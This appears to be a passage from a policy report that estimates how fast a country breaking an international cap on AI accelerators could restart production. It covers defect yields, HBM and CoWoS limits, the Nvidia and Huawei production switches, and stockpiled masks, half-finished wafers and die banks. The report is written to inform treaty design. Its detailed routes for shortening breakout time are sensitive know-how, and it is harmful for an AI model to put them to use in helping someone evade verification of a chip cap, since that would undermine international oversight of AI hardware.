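With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a wafer gives about 580 good phone processors or 29 good accelerator dies. Wccftech equates 20,000 to 30,000 wafers of 4-nanometer phone chips with 15 to 20 million chips. That is about 700 per wafer, somewhat more than 580, presumably because cheaper phones use slightly smaller dies.

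The bottom row shows that a fab can get a good yield on phone chips but a poor one on accelerators. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 defects cuts the phone maker's output by less than a tenth but the accelerator maker's by more than half. This may be one reason accelerators have tended to reach a new node after phone processors. It also means that a country's record with phone chips is little help in estimating how many accelerators it could make, unless its defect density is known.

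The formula is too pessimistic for large dies in two respects. Defects tend to cluster, so several often land on the same die and spare its neighbors. More importantly, an accelerator consists mostly of many copies of the same core, and its maker can switch off the faulty ones. The full H100 design has 144 of these cores, but the standard version uses only 132. If faults in 70 percent of the die's area did no serious harm in this way, only defects in the remaining 2.4 square centimeters would count. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the yield would be

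$$e^{-2.4 \times 0.1} \approx 79\%$$

or about 50 usable dies per wafer instead of 29. A violator could go further and accept dies with even more cores switched off, as long as the rest worked reliably.

### How fast yield improves

A new process starts with many defects, which engineers spend years reducing. In July 2026, TSMC reported a yield of almost 90 percent for a block of memory on its A14 node, which is due to enter volume production in 2028. Such a block is far smaller than an accelerator die, so the same defect density would ruin a much larger share of accelerators.

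A switch within a mature node avoids most of this work. Random defects come mainly from the machines, materials and process steps, so the first accelerators would start with roughly the defect density that the phone chips had reached. A cap that exempts phone chips therefore lets a fab keep improving the process it might later use to make accelerators, because each phone wafer gives its engineers more practice and data.

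The remaining problems come from the new design, like the one that made Nvidia change a mask on Blackwell. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that perfecting the process for a chip and raising its yield and volume takes around 24 weeks. This is an industry average that includes harder cases than a mature node, and a later version of an existing accelerator would probably take less time.

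Yield can't improve much faster than wafers move through the fab. Inspection during processing finds some problems within days, but electrical tests on complete dies have to wait until the end of the cycle, and engineers need another pass to check each correction. In 24 weeks, there is time for one full pass at the normal pace of 120 days, or three in a row at the priority pace of 49 days. Finding faults early may be a violator's best use of priority lots, because a fault found in an early lot can save thousands of wafers behind it.

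A violator could make up for a poor yield by processing more wafers. At a yield of 20 percent, it would need a little over twice as many as at 45 percent to get the same number of good dies. A government that had taken over a country's capacity for making phone chips might have enough wafers to do this.

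## Packaging, memory and the number of accelerators

The number of accelerators a violator could make depends on its supply of HBM and packaging as well as on its fab.

### Joining the dies and the memory

An HBM stack usually holds 8 or 12 memory dies, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. The dies are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. Nearly all HBM comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

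CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is also the order of assembly. Machines place tested processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the short, dense wires between them. The interposers are still part of a wafer at this point. The packager then cuts the wafer apart, mounts each piece on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board, and tests the finished accelerator. Interposers can be very large, and 张 reports that TSMC already mass-produces packages with five times the area that a scanner can print in one exposure.

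If a package fails, the packager has to throw away the processor dies and HBM attached to it. TSMC loses little this way because its CoWoS yield is above 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper Digitimes. A violator that relied on a less experienced packager with a yield of 80 percent would waste a fifth of its dies and memory.

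Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, assumes that testing and cutting a finished Nvidia wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more. The total is 9 to 12 weeks, compared with the six weeks used earlier for ordinary chips. Adding the 17 weeks in the fab gives 26 to 29 weeks, so a violator with a finished design and masks should expect its first accelerators after six to seven months at the normal pace, rather than about five. Priority lots would still shorten this.

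### Which part has limited production

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon designed most of the world's leading accelerators in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these four companies used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers (processor wafers on the 3- to 5-nanometer nodes). Most of the remaining logic wafers went to phone, PC and network chips.

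Few of these quantities are public, so Epoch estimated them indirectly. For the supply of logic wafers, it divided TSMC's revenue from each node by a likely price per wafer, then scaled up to include other manufacturers. For HBM it used Micron's estimates of the market's value, and for packaging it used analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity. To estimate demand, it multiplied its estimate of each company's accelerator sales by the wafers, packaging and memory that each accelerator needs. It then repeated the calculation many times with different plausible values to get a range. Errors in sales or yields could shift the percentages, but only enormous errors would close the gap between 12% and 90%.

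Epoch also assumed a delay between making the parts and shipping the accelerator, of about 16 weeks for logic dies and 8 weeks for packaging. It's unclear whether the 16 weeks run from the start or the end of wafer processing. If they run from the start, only eight weeks remain for the fab, about half the normal time. They more likely run from the end, because TSMC earns revenue when it ships wafers. But then a die would wait eight weeks between the fab and packaging, which is longer than testing and cutting should take.

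In its fuller documentation, Epoch counts explicitly from the finished wafer and uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, which fits the other steps better. The same documentation gives slightly different shares, about 90 percent of HBM, 87 percent of CoWoS and 10 percent of logic wafers. The logic share differs mostly because a longer delay compares the accelerators with an earlier period, when TSMC made fewer wafers in total. Both versions imply that the four companies used roughly 400,000 logic wafers.

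With unlimited HBM and packaging, the world's advanced fabs could therefore have made eight to ten times as many accelerators in 2025. The scarcest part changed from packaging to HBM during this period. The four companies used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity around the end of 2024, but their share fell to about 85 percent after TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic as a softer limit in those years, because accelerator designers could outbid phone makers for existing wafers, whereas more HBM or packaging required new capacity.

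By March 2026, the tightest limit seemed to have moved again. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) argue that logic wafers had become the main bottleneck and that CoWoS was easing. Nearly all the major accelerator families were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer node, N3, at the same time. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures include the CPUs and network chips that work alongside accelerators and cover only one node, so they are compatible with Epoch's 12 percent. TSMC couldn't quickly add N3 capacity because it had run out of cleanroom space, and its capital spending had not passed its previous peak until 2025.

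Packaging didn't stay easy to get for long. In July, Wei told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and that testing machines were also scarce. He welcomed competing packagers because they would help TSMC sell more wafers, which implies that wafers were not the only limit. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that all three were in short supply. Other parts can also hold up deliveries. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* lists circuit boards and optical components among Broadcom's shortages in December.

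All these shortages arose while customers were buying as many accelerators as they could. A cap would idle wafer, HBM and packaging capacity together, and breakout would depend on how much of each still existed years later.

### The smallest of three limits

An accelerator needs all three parts, so the scarcest one sets the production rate:

$$R = \min\left(W a,\; C b,\; \frac{H}{h}\right)$$

*W* is the number of logic wafers the fab finishes in a given period, and *a* is the number of accelerators each wafer supplies. *C* and *b* are the corresponding numbers for CoWoS wafers. *H* is the supply of HBM in gigabytes, and *h* is the amount in each accelerator.

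Chiam and colleagues provide the figures for the first limit. They expected phone makers to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, which is about 36,000 a month, or a fifth of the 175,000 that TSMC could make each month by June, according to Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*. If a quarter of the phone wafers went to accelerators instead, they could supply about 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs:

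$$437{,}000 \times 0.25 \approx 109{,}000 \text{ wafers}$$

$$\frac{700{,}000}{109{,}000} \approx 6.4 \text{ GPUs per wafer}$$

This seems low, because a wafer could hold around 29 to 50 usable dies the size of an H100's, and a Rubin has two large processor dies. Chiam and colleagues may have included the CPUs and network chips that Nvidia sells with Rubin, which also use N3. A violator could make those on other nodes and get more GPUs from each N3 wafer. The same 109,000 wafers could instead supply about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 accelerators.

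A cap would probably also increase the number of wafers available to switch. Accelerators have been pushing phone chips off N3, and a cap would reverse this, since TSMC would have to find other customers for the capacity. The 0.7 million figure is therefore conservative. Switching all 437,000 wafers would give about 2.8 million Rubin GPUs a year.

Chiam and colleagues note that their estimate holds only if there is also enough memory and packaging. The amounts needed are fairly small compared with those industries. Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 0.7 million need about 200 million gigabytes. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply total HBM demand of about 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026, so the Rubins would use just under 5 percent of it.

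A CoWoS wafer might hold about 12 Rubins, judging by the area of the dies and HBM stacks, so packaging the 0.7 million GPUs would take about 4,900 wafers a month. Epoch expects TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000. If capacity were 110,000, the GPUs would use between 4 and 5 percent of it.

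The table applies the formula to a violator that switches a quarter of the phone wafers. It assumes that HBM and packaging shrink by the same proportion and that the violator can use everything that remains.

| Share of 2026 HBM and packaging still operating | Wafer limit, GPUs a year | Packaging limit, GPUs a year | HBM limit, GPUs a year | Rubin GPUs made a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 million | 15.8 million | 15.0 million | 0.7 million |
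| 10% | 0.7 million | 1.6 million | 1.5 million | 0.7 million |
| 3% | 0.7 million | 0.48 million | 0.45 million | 0.45 million |
| 1% | 0.7 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million | 0.15 million |
| 0% | 0.7 million | none | none | none |

Even if 90 percent of HBM and packaging capacity closed, the violator could package every die from those wafers. Output would fall only if more than about 95 percent closed, or more than about 81 percent if the violator switched all the phone wafers.

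These rates matter for breakout time. Once production was running, making 100,000 Rubin GPUs would take less than two months at 0.7 million a year, but eight months at 0.15 million.

### What a cap would leave open

A strict ban on new accelerators would remove most of the demand for HBM. Its makers would have a good reason to switch to ordinary DRAM, because by March 2026 they were earning about as much on it as on HBM, and sometimes more. The fabs that make the memory dies would stay open, but the machines that stack and test the dies would be mostly idle, and their owners might sell or scrap them.

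It's harder to predict how much packaging capacity would survive a ban. The four big accelerator designers didn't use about 13 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, but Epoch thinks some of that went to other companies' AI chips and some was idle. Some server and PC processors also need advanced packaging, and a violator would need only a few percent of today's capacity, so HBM would probably be the tighter limit.

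A quota is different, because plants would stay open to supply the legal accelerators. Suppose governments allowed a tenth of 2026 production, and the HBM industry shrank to exactly that size. The table's 10 percent row shows enough HBM for the violator, but legal accelerators would already be using all of it. Switching phone wafers to accelerators would not increase the world's total accelerator output. The violator could gain only by taking HBM from legal production, perhaps including its own. If the HBM industry kept spare capacity, the violator could use that first.

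A quota would therefore be much harder to exceed if governments also limited HBM production capacity. A country with an advanced fab may have to import its HBM, and suppliers could stop selling to it once they noticed a breakout. The country could avoid this problem by stockpiling HBM beforehand.

### How long packaging takes to rebuild

The longest wait is for packaging machines. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that equipment makers needed at least seven to nine months to deliver them. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave a delivery time of up to eight months. The packager would then need perhaps two or three months to install the machines and tune the process, so it could start packaging 9 to 12 months after ordering.

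After that, capacity could grow fast. According to Epoch's figures, TSMC went from about 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. It added an average of 2,300 wafers of monthly capacity each month, so it took roughly two months to add the 4,900 needed for 0.7 million Rubins. A violator without TSMC's staff and suppliers would be slower, but it would need only a small fraction of TSMC's capacity.

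Current delivery times also reflect full order books. Under a long-standing cap, equipment makers might have machines in stock or might have stopped making them. If the violator's packaging plants were idle but still had their machines, they could probably restart within a few months.

A violator might not have to rebuild packaging capacity. TSMC has sent CoWoS work to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200 accelerators for China. Intel has its own method, EMIB, which connects dies through small pieces of silicon in the substrate instead of one large interposer. Amazon and Google are both adopting it to some degree. ASE, Amkor and Intel also package many other products, so they would keep their plants and skilled staff under a cap. A violator wouldn't need TSMC's scale, even if *How to Catch a GPU* is right that nobody else can match it.

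### How long HBM takes to rebuild

There seems to be no public estimate of how long a closed HBM line would take to reopen. Epoch expects the current HBM shortage to last through 2027, even though customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix lines. That suggests HBM capacity grows slowly. But the industry is trying to meet huge and rising demand, whereas a violator might need only a twentieth of the 2026 supply.

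The wafers themselves would be easy to find. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4, the generation Rubin uses, needs nearly four times as much. Even at four times, the memory for 0.7 million Rubins would take less than 2 percent of the world's DRAM capacity. A DRAM maker could process these wafers while it waited for the machines to stack them.

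If stacking machines took as long to deliver and install as packaging machines, the first stacks might be ready after 10 to 13 months. This assumes the maker still had a working HBM design and people who had recently produced it. A company new to HBM would take longer. Even Micron, which already makes HBM, was having trouble in early 2026 reaching the speeds Nvidia wanted for HBM4, but a violator could settle for an older, slower type of HBM.

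The next table shows the estimated fixed delay for a violator that already has an accelerator design and masks, and that orders any missing machines on the first day. The delay includes about two months for packaging, assembly and testing.

| Plants open when the violator decides to switch | Delay to the first finished accelerators |
|---|---|
| HBM and packaging | about 6 to 7 months |
| HBM only | about 11 to 14 months |
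| Neither, but DRAM fabs are open | about 12 to 15 months, or longer if HBM yields are poor |

Closing both the HBM and packaging industries could therefore roughly double the fixed delay. Rebuilding both takes little longer than rebuilding packaging alone, because the work can happen at the same time. It can also happen during chip design. A violator with no design would need about 15 months even at Jalapeño's pace, and could probably reopen its HBM and packaging plants in that time.

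### Doing without HBM

Some processors use cheaper memory. A PC graphics card, for example, has GDDR memory chips on the circuit board around an ordinary package, so it needs neither HBM nor an interposer. Nvidia's RTX 5090 card has 32 gigabytes of GDDR and can read about 1.8 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes of HBM and about 3.35 terabytes a second for an H100.

How much slower memory matters depends on the work. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the processor has to read nearly all the active weights (the model's learned numbers) for each new word, but does only a couple of calculations with each weight. An H100 can do about 300 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. In training, the processor uses each weight it reads for thousands of words at once, so slower memory does less harm.

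Limited capacity is a bigger problem for training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 13 H100s or 32 of the graphics cards. Training needs several times more memory than this for intermediate results. The model has to be split among more processors, which spend more time exchanging data over slower links. A chip that keeps everything in memory on its own die avoids slow reads but has very little room. Groq's first chip holds 230 megabytes, so the same model would need more than 4,000 of them.

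Memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The big designers would hardly pay so much for HBM if GDDR worked nearly as well. But a violator might be unable to get HBM. The 109,000 wafers could supply 3 to 5 million H100-sized dies a year if HBM and advanced packaging no longer limited production. Even if each were only a third as useful as an H100, together they would equal at least a million H100s.

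The violator would still need a suitable design. An existing accelerator can't switch to GDDR as it is, because its memory circuits and connections only work with HBM. Engineers would have to redesign part of the chip, which could take many months. A company that makes graphics processors would already have a design, and if the cap allowed those chips, its fab might not need to switch. A definition of AI chips that depended on HBM would not cover graphics processors that use GDDR. The MIRI draft's limit on clusters would still apply, but only once someone had connected the chips.

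## Production lines that have changed products

The estimate so far is that a violator would need six to seven months to make its first accelerators if it already had a finished design and masks, and if HBM and packaging plants were still open. Nobody has tried this under a cap, but chipmakers often change what their lines produce, and a few recent cases offer a rough check on the estimate. The times that companies and reporters give for these cases are hard to compare because they include both the physical work and waits for fab capacity, customers' orders and export licenses.

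### Nvidia's H20

The H20 is a weakened accelerator that Nvidia designed for China in 2023 to comply with US export controls. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license for it, which halted sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for excess H20 inventory (Caixin Global, 2025). It also had to void customers' orders and cancel the capacity it had booked at TSMC, which switched the lines to chips for its other customers (Dunya News, *Nvidia's China restart faces production obstacles, The Information reports*). TSMC had reassigned the capacity by mid-July, when the government promised to license the H20 after all, so the switch took about three months at most.

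Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in Beijing that week that restoring production would be slower. Engineering Review reports his estimate as about nine months from placing wafer orders to delivering finished computing products. The estimate of six to seven months runs only from the first wafer entering the fab to a tested accelerator. Huang's also includes any wait for a place in the fab, and perhaps the assembly of boards or servers. These could easily account for the extra two or three months.

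TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Production Faces Challenges?* (2025) cites industry insiders who said that TSMC's 4-nanometer lines were fully booked, with little room for urgent orders. Nvidia was also waiting for its customers to place new orders. Liu and Zheng (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Hails China's AI Innovation*, quote Huang as saying that the first unknown was when those orders would come, and that the supply chain could restart only then.

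Later that month, Nvidia reportedly ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, on top of 600,000 to 700,000 in stock, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to China demand*. The H20's processor die is the same size as an H100's, so the order would need about 6,000 to 10,000 wafers at 29 to 50 usable dies per wafer. A line that starts 25,000 wafers a month could start that many in less than two weeks. TSMC could have made room by delaying other customers' orders slightly, so any long wait for a production slot would have come from its commitments to those customers.

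Huang's nine-month forecast could not be checked against actual deliveries, because Nvidia's sales of data center chips to China were essentially nil by the autumn, as Fortune (2025) reported. Huang also had a reason to give a cautious figure, since customers would have held Nvidia to a shorter one.

### Nvidia's H200

The H200 is a much stronger accelerator from the same Hopper generation. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. By then Nvidia had mostly stopped making Hopper chips so it could focus on Blackwell, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*.

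Chinese companies soon ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and asked TSMC to make more, with work expected to start in the second quarter, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). That meant a wait of three to six months before the first new wafer entered the fab. TSMC already had the masks and long experience with the chip, so nearly all of this wait must have been for capacity. Some production may have started sooner, because Caixin Global (2026) reported in January that Nvidia was resuming it.

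In early March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had halted H200 production and moved its capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026) adds that if policy changed, Nvidia could reallocate or expand capacity for the H200 within about three months and supply customers from stock in the meantime.

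Three months is too short to make an H200 from a blank wafer. Even a priority lot would need about 16 to 19 weeks, including packaging and testing. The three months are more likely the time needed to get the capacity back. The first chips would then take another six to seven months, for a total of nine to ten months, which is close to Huang's figure for the H20. But the remark about stock suggests that the sources expected new chips after three months, which would be possible if Nvidia had kept partly processed wafers or unpackaged dies.

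It's also unclear what capacity Nvidia moved. The H200 uses TSMC's 4-nanometer technology and Rubin uses 3-nanometer, so TSMC couldn't simply load Rubin's masks into the machines that had been printing H200s. Much of the capacity may have been in packaging, which both products need.

The halt was brief, and on March 17 Huang said that Nvidia had licenses and purchase orders for many Chinese customers and was restarting production (Axios, *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*). He said the outlook had been different a couple of weeks earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). Nvidia therefore reversed its plans in much less time than a wafer takes to pass through the fab.

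Few of the chips have reached mainland China since. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) described deliveries as still negligible in July. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The Chinese government wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to protect domestic chipmakers. It allowed them to use the chips in Hong Kong, but The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* notes that Hong Kong lacked suitable data centers and electricity. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

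Nvidia had assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter ending in late October. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there, or nearly 100,000 chips if each cost $25,000. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

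These deliveries are weak evidence of how fast production restarted, because reports of Nvidia's stock conflict. Reuters put it at 700,000 in December 2025, but the Financial Times reported in March that Nvidia had made only about 250,000, presumably counting those meant for China. If the Financial Times is right, Nvidia had made at least 250,000 more by August, when the stock was about half a million. At the normal pace, those would have come from wafers started before the March announcement. If Reuters is right, every chip delivered since could have come from the December stock. Either way, hundreds of thousands of finished H200s existed when the US government approved sales, and the first sizable deliveries came eight months later.

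### Huawei's phones and accelerators

Huawei's shift from making phone chips to making more accelerators is the closest commercial match to a breakout. In February 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei was using a single facility for both its Ascend accelerators and the Kirin processors in its Mate 60 phones. Yields were poor, so the facility couldn't make enough of both. Huawei prioritized Ascend and slowed its phone production.

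Huawei had working designs and masks for both products, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, could make both on the same 7-nanometer-class process. The switch therefore only required starting more lots of one and fewer of the other. The report didn't say when Huawei made the change or how many wafers it moved, so outsiders can't tell how long the switch took. But SMIC has no EUV scanners and has to print the finest layers with several optical exposures, so the older estimates for 7 nanometers should still apply. By those estimates, at 1 to 1.5 days per layer, the extra Ascend dies would have left the fab about three to four months after the decision, and then needed packaging.

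Huawei was the customer for both chips, so it could decide to switch production without buying out another company's booking. In this respect, it was more like a government than Nvidia was. It did lose phone sales, and a poor yield makes that loss larger. With 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a wafer holds about 525 good phone processors or 13 good accelerator dies, so each accelerator die displaces about 40 phone processors. With 0.1 defects, it displaces about 20. A government might accept either loss for a few months, but a phone company probably would not.

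We can't judge how well the switch worked from Ascend production over the next two years, because Huawei also had a large stock of dies made by TSMC. According to SemiAnalysis, that stock got Huawei through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC increased its output. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would then no longer limit Ascend production. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that the 910C was already sold out and that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace the H200.

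According to Epoch AI, Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that share a compute die but have different memory. Huawei can therefore start wafers before deciding how many of each version to make. One version has 128 gigabytes of Huawei's custom memory, and the other has 144 gigabytes with two and a half times the bandwidth. Having its own memory may make Huawei less dependent on the foreign companies that dominate HBM, though that depends on how much its suppliers can produce.

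### TSMC's 3-nanometer node

TSMC's N3 began earning revenue in 2023 and at first made mostly phone and PC chips. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI's share of its output will rise from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent in 2027. That would cut the share left for other products from just over 40 percent to 14 percent. If total output stayed the same, phone and PC makers would lose about two-thirds of their wafers in a year. If output grew by 20 percent, they would still lose about 60 percent.

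This is a large switch on lines that keep running, and no technical obstacle seems to have slowed it much. Its pace depended on chip designs and wafer supply. Companies first needed accelerators designed for N3, since Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4-nanometer process. Google's TPU v7 was already in production in 2025, and Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin followed in 2026. TSMC also had to find wafers for these chips. Some phone makers were moving to its 2-nanometer node anyway, and others were likely to cut orders because expensive memory was raising phone prices and reducing demand.

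The forecast schedule for Trainium3 is consistent with the estimate of six to seven months for the physical time. Chiam and colleagues expected its first production wafers to enter the fab in early 2026 and its output to rise sharply in the second half of the year, a gap of roughly six months. The forecast's dates are vague, so they could also fit a gap of five or eight months.

TSMC already decides which customers get wafers. Chiam and colleagues call it a "kingmaker" and say that it clearly favored AI customers in 2026, because their large dies and complex packages sell for more and AI accounts for most of its growth. They expected its N3 capacity to fall short of demand for another two years. Until then, a customer could get many more wafers only if TSMC gave other customers fewer.

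They also expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100 percent of its nominal capacity in late 2026, partly by moving some process layers to other fabs. Customers wait longest when a fab is this full, and Nvidia's attempts to restart production came during the same boom, though on an older node. Under a cap, TSMC would lose much of its accelerator business, and unless phone and PC makers bought the freed capacity, even a commercial customer might get a slot quickly.

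### How much of the time was waiting

The table separates the physical work from the waiting as far as the reports allow.

| Case | Reported time | Likely physical work | Likely waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, July 2025 forecast | 9 months from wafer order to finished products | 6 to 7 months, plus any server assembly | up to 3 months for fab capacity |
| H200, new order in December 2025 | 3 to 6 months until work starts | almost none | 3 to 6 months for fab capacity |
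| H200, March 2026 estimate | about 3 months to bring capacity back | unclear | probably most of it |
| H200, finished chips in stock | 8 months from US approval to the first sizable deliveries | none | 8 months for licenses, orders and Chinese approval |
| Huawei, early 2024 | none given | 3 to 4 months in the fab, plus packaging | probably little |
| Trainium3, 2026 forecast | roughly 6 months from first wafers to high output | roughly 6 months | none included |

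These cases are consistent with the estimate of six to seven months, but they don't confirm it precisely. Most of the figures are forecasts, and several come from unnamed sources.

### Whether a government would be faster

A government could avoid most of the waiting. It could order a fab to put accelerators ahead of every other product, much as the US government can already prioritize defense orders under the Defense Production Act. Displaced customers might sue or demand compensation, but that wouldn't delay the wafers. Accelerators for domestic use wouldn't need export licenses, and the government wouldn't have to wait for commercial orders. Huang's nine months would shrink to six or seven, and priority lots could deliver the first units in about four.

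Such an order would apply only to companies under the government's control, though. Taiwan's government could make TSMC postpone phone wafers, but it couldn't make a South Korean company deliver HBM.

A violator might also begin much less prepared than Nvidia or Huawei. Both had working designs, masks that had already produced good chips, and software that customers were using. Nvidia also had HBM suppliers and packagers running at full capacity for its other products. A country that had made only phone chips might have none of this. If so, it would need 15 months or more, and a government order would do little to shorten that time.

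The length of the interruption probably matters too. Nvidia stopped ordering H20s for only a few months. It had been cutting back Hopper production for longer, but the engineers who knew the chips were still working on similar ones. After several years under a cap, some of those engineers would have left the industry, and some suppliers would have stopped making the parts. There seems to be no public case of a company restarting production of an advanced accelerator after a gap that long.

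## Masks, wafers and dies prepared in advance

A country with a hundred million spare phone processors would need as long to make its first accelerator as a country with none. The fab fixes a die's circuits when it prints them, and no later step can turn a phone processor into an accelerator. Half-finished phone wafers don't help either, because their transistors are already in the wrong places. A stock of low-enriched uranium (LEU), by contrast, brings a country closer to a bomb, because much of the enrichment work is already done and centrifuges can do the rest.

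However, a government could sell the spare chips while its fab made accelerators, which would postpone a phone shortage and, in a covert breakout, keep deliveries looking normal.

A violator can shorten the fixed delay only by stockpiling the accelerator's own parts, or permitted products that contain its die. If the design and masks are finished and HBM and packaging plants are open, the first accelerators take 26 to 29 weeks at the normal pace. Most of the stocks described below shorten that time.

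### Mask sets kept from before the cap

Old masks save the least time, the two to seven weeks a mask shop would need to make new ones. Chipmakers routinely keep them. One agreement between TSMC and the chip designer IDT, in the *Reticle Holds Sample Clauses* from Law Insider's contract database, requires TSMC to keep IDT's masks for at least 18 months after the last delivery of wafers, and for longer if IDT expects more orders. Once IDT no longer needs the masks, TSMC returns or destroys them, as IDT chooses.

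The masks may also be stored outside the fab. Under a contract in Law Insider's *Archived Reticles Clause Samples*, masks unused for 12 months can be moved to an off-site store belonging to the chip company LSI.

Masks can probably last for many years. TSMC's *Mask Services* lists regular checks for static damage, scratches, particles and aging. Haze can grow on the glass during storage, but Toppan's *Repell, Reclean, & Recycling* describes a quick cleaning service that makes hazed masks usable again. Texas Instruments' *Product life cycle* (2026) says its products typically stay on sale for 10 to 15 years, so the company presumably keeps or replaces their masks for that long. Most of those chips are much simpler than accelerators.

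Destroying the masks would achieve little if the violator still had the design file, because a mask shop could make an identical set from it, and anyone can copy the file.

### Wafers held part-way through processing

Fabs sometimes deliberately pause a lot, or batch of wafers, before it is finished. Law Insider's *Lot Splits and Lot Holds* quotes a contract that lets AMD request these holds. The contract limits how long they last and what share of AMD's unfinished wafers they cover, but the public copy omits both numbers. In TSMC's contract with IDT, the place where held wafers wait is called the "Wafer Bank", according to Law Insider's *Work-in-Process Reporting Sample Clauses*.

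Designers use these holds to prepare for mistakes in the wiring. A commenter on SemiAnalysis, apparently a chip engineer, says many wafers wait at the contact stage, when the transistors are complete and the fab is about to connect them to the wiring.

The time left depends on how many layers remain. If 40 of an accelerator's 80 mask layers were still to come, at 1.5 days each, the fab would need another 60 days, or about nine weeks. Testing, cutting and packaging would add 9 to 12 weeks, for a total of 18 to 21 weeks.

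There seems to be no public figure for how long a half-finished wafer can be stored, even if the fab stops at a safe point. The German chipmaker Infineon (2025) sets a limit of 36 months for finished wafers in sealed bags or nitrogen cabinets. Unfinished wafers lack the protective top layer, so they probably keep for less time.

The startup Taalas writes a language model's weights into nearly finished wafers. Max Cherney of Reuters reports that it customizes only two of the metal layers in a chip of roughly 100 layers. TSMC then takes about two months to finish the chip, compared with roughly six to fabricate Nvidia's Blackwell. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) also gives two months, counted from receiving the weights to having working cards. AMD bought Taalas in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire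 AI models into silicon* (2026).

A stockpile of these wafers would be unusually useful to a violator because the chip keeps all its memory on the die and needs no HBM. Each finished chip can run only one model and can't train a new one, but a government that already had a powerful model could use the chips to run many copies of it. The first version holds 8 billion weights. Taalas expects the next to hold 20 billion, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 of those chips.

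### Die banks

A die bank is a store of finished but unpackaged dies. Producing the first accelerators from it takes 9 to 12 weeks if the dies are still on whole wafers, or about eight weeks if they have already been tested and cut.

Die banks are an established part of the industry. Rochester Electronics, which supplies chips that their original makers have discontinued, held more than ten billion dies in 2014, some of them from 1968, according to Regnier's *The world's largest wafer bank has tripled in size at Rochester Electronics* (2014). Zafar's *NVIDIA Won’t Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report* reported that Nvidia's stock of H20s in 2025 included chips it had not yet packaged.

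Infineon allows 36 months of storage for whole wafers and for loose dies in trays, but only six months for most cut wafers still on their adhesive film. Dies stored longer are more likely to fail, but many would still work. Rochester's oldest stock suggests that simple dies can last for decades.

A useful die bank could also be small. At 29 to 50 usable H100-sized dies per wafer, 100,000 single-die accelerators would need about 2,000 to 3,500 wafers, which would fit in 80 to 140 of the fab's standard carriers.

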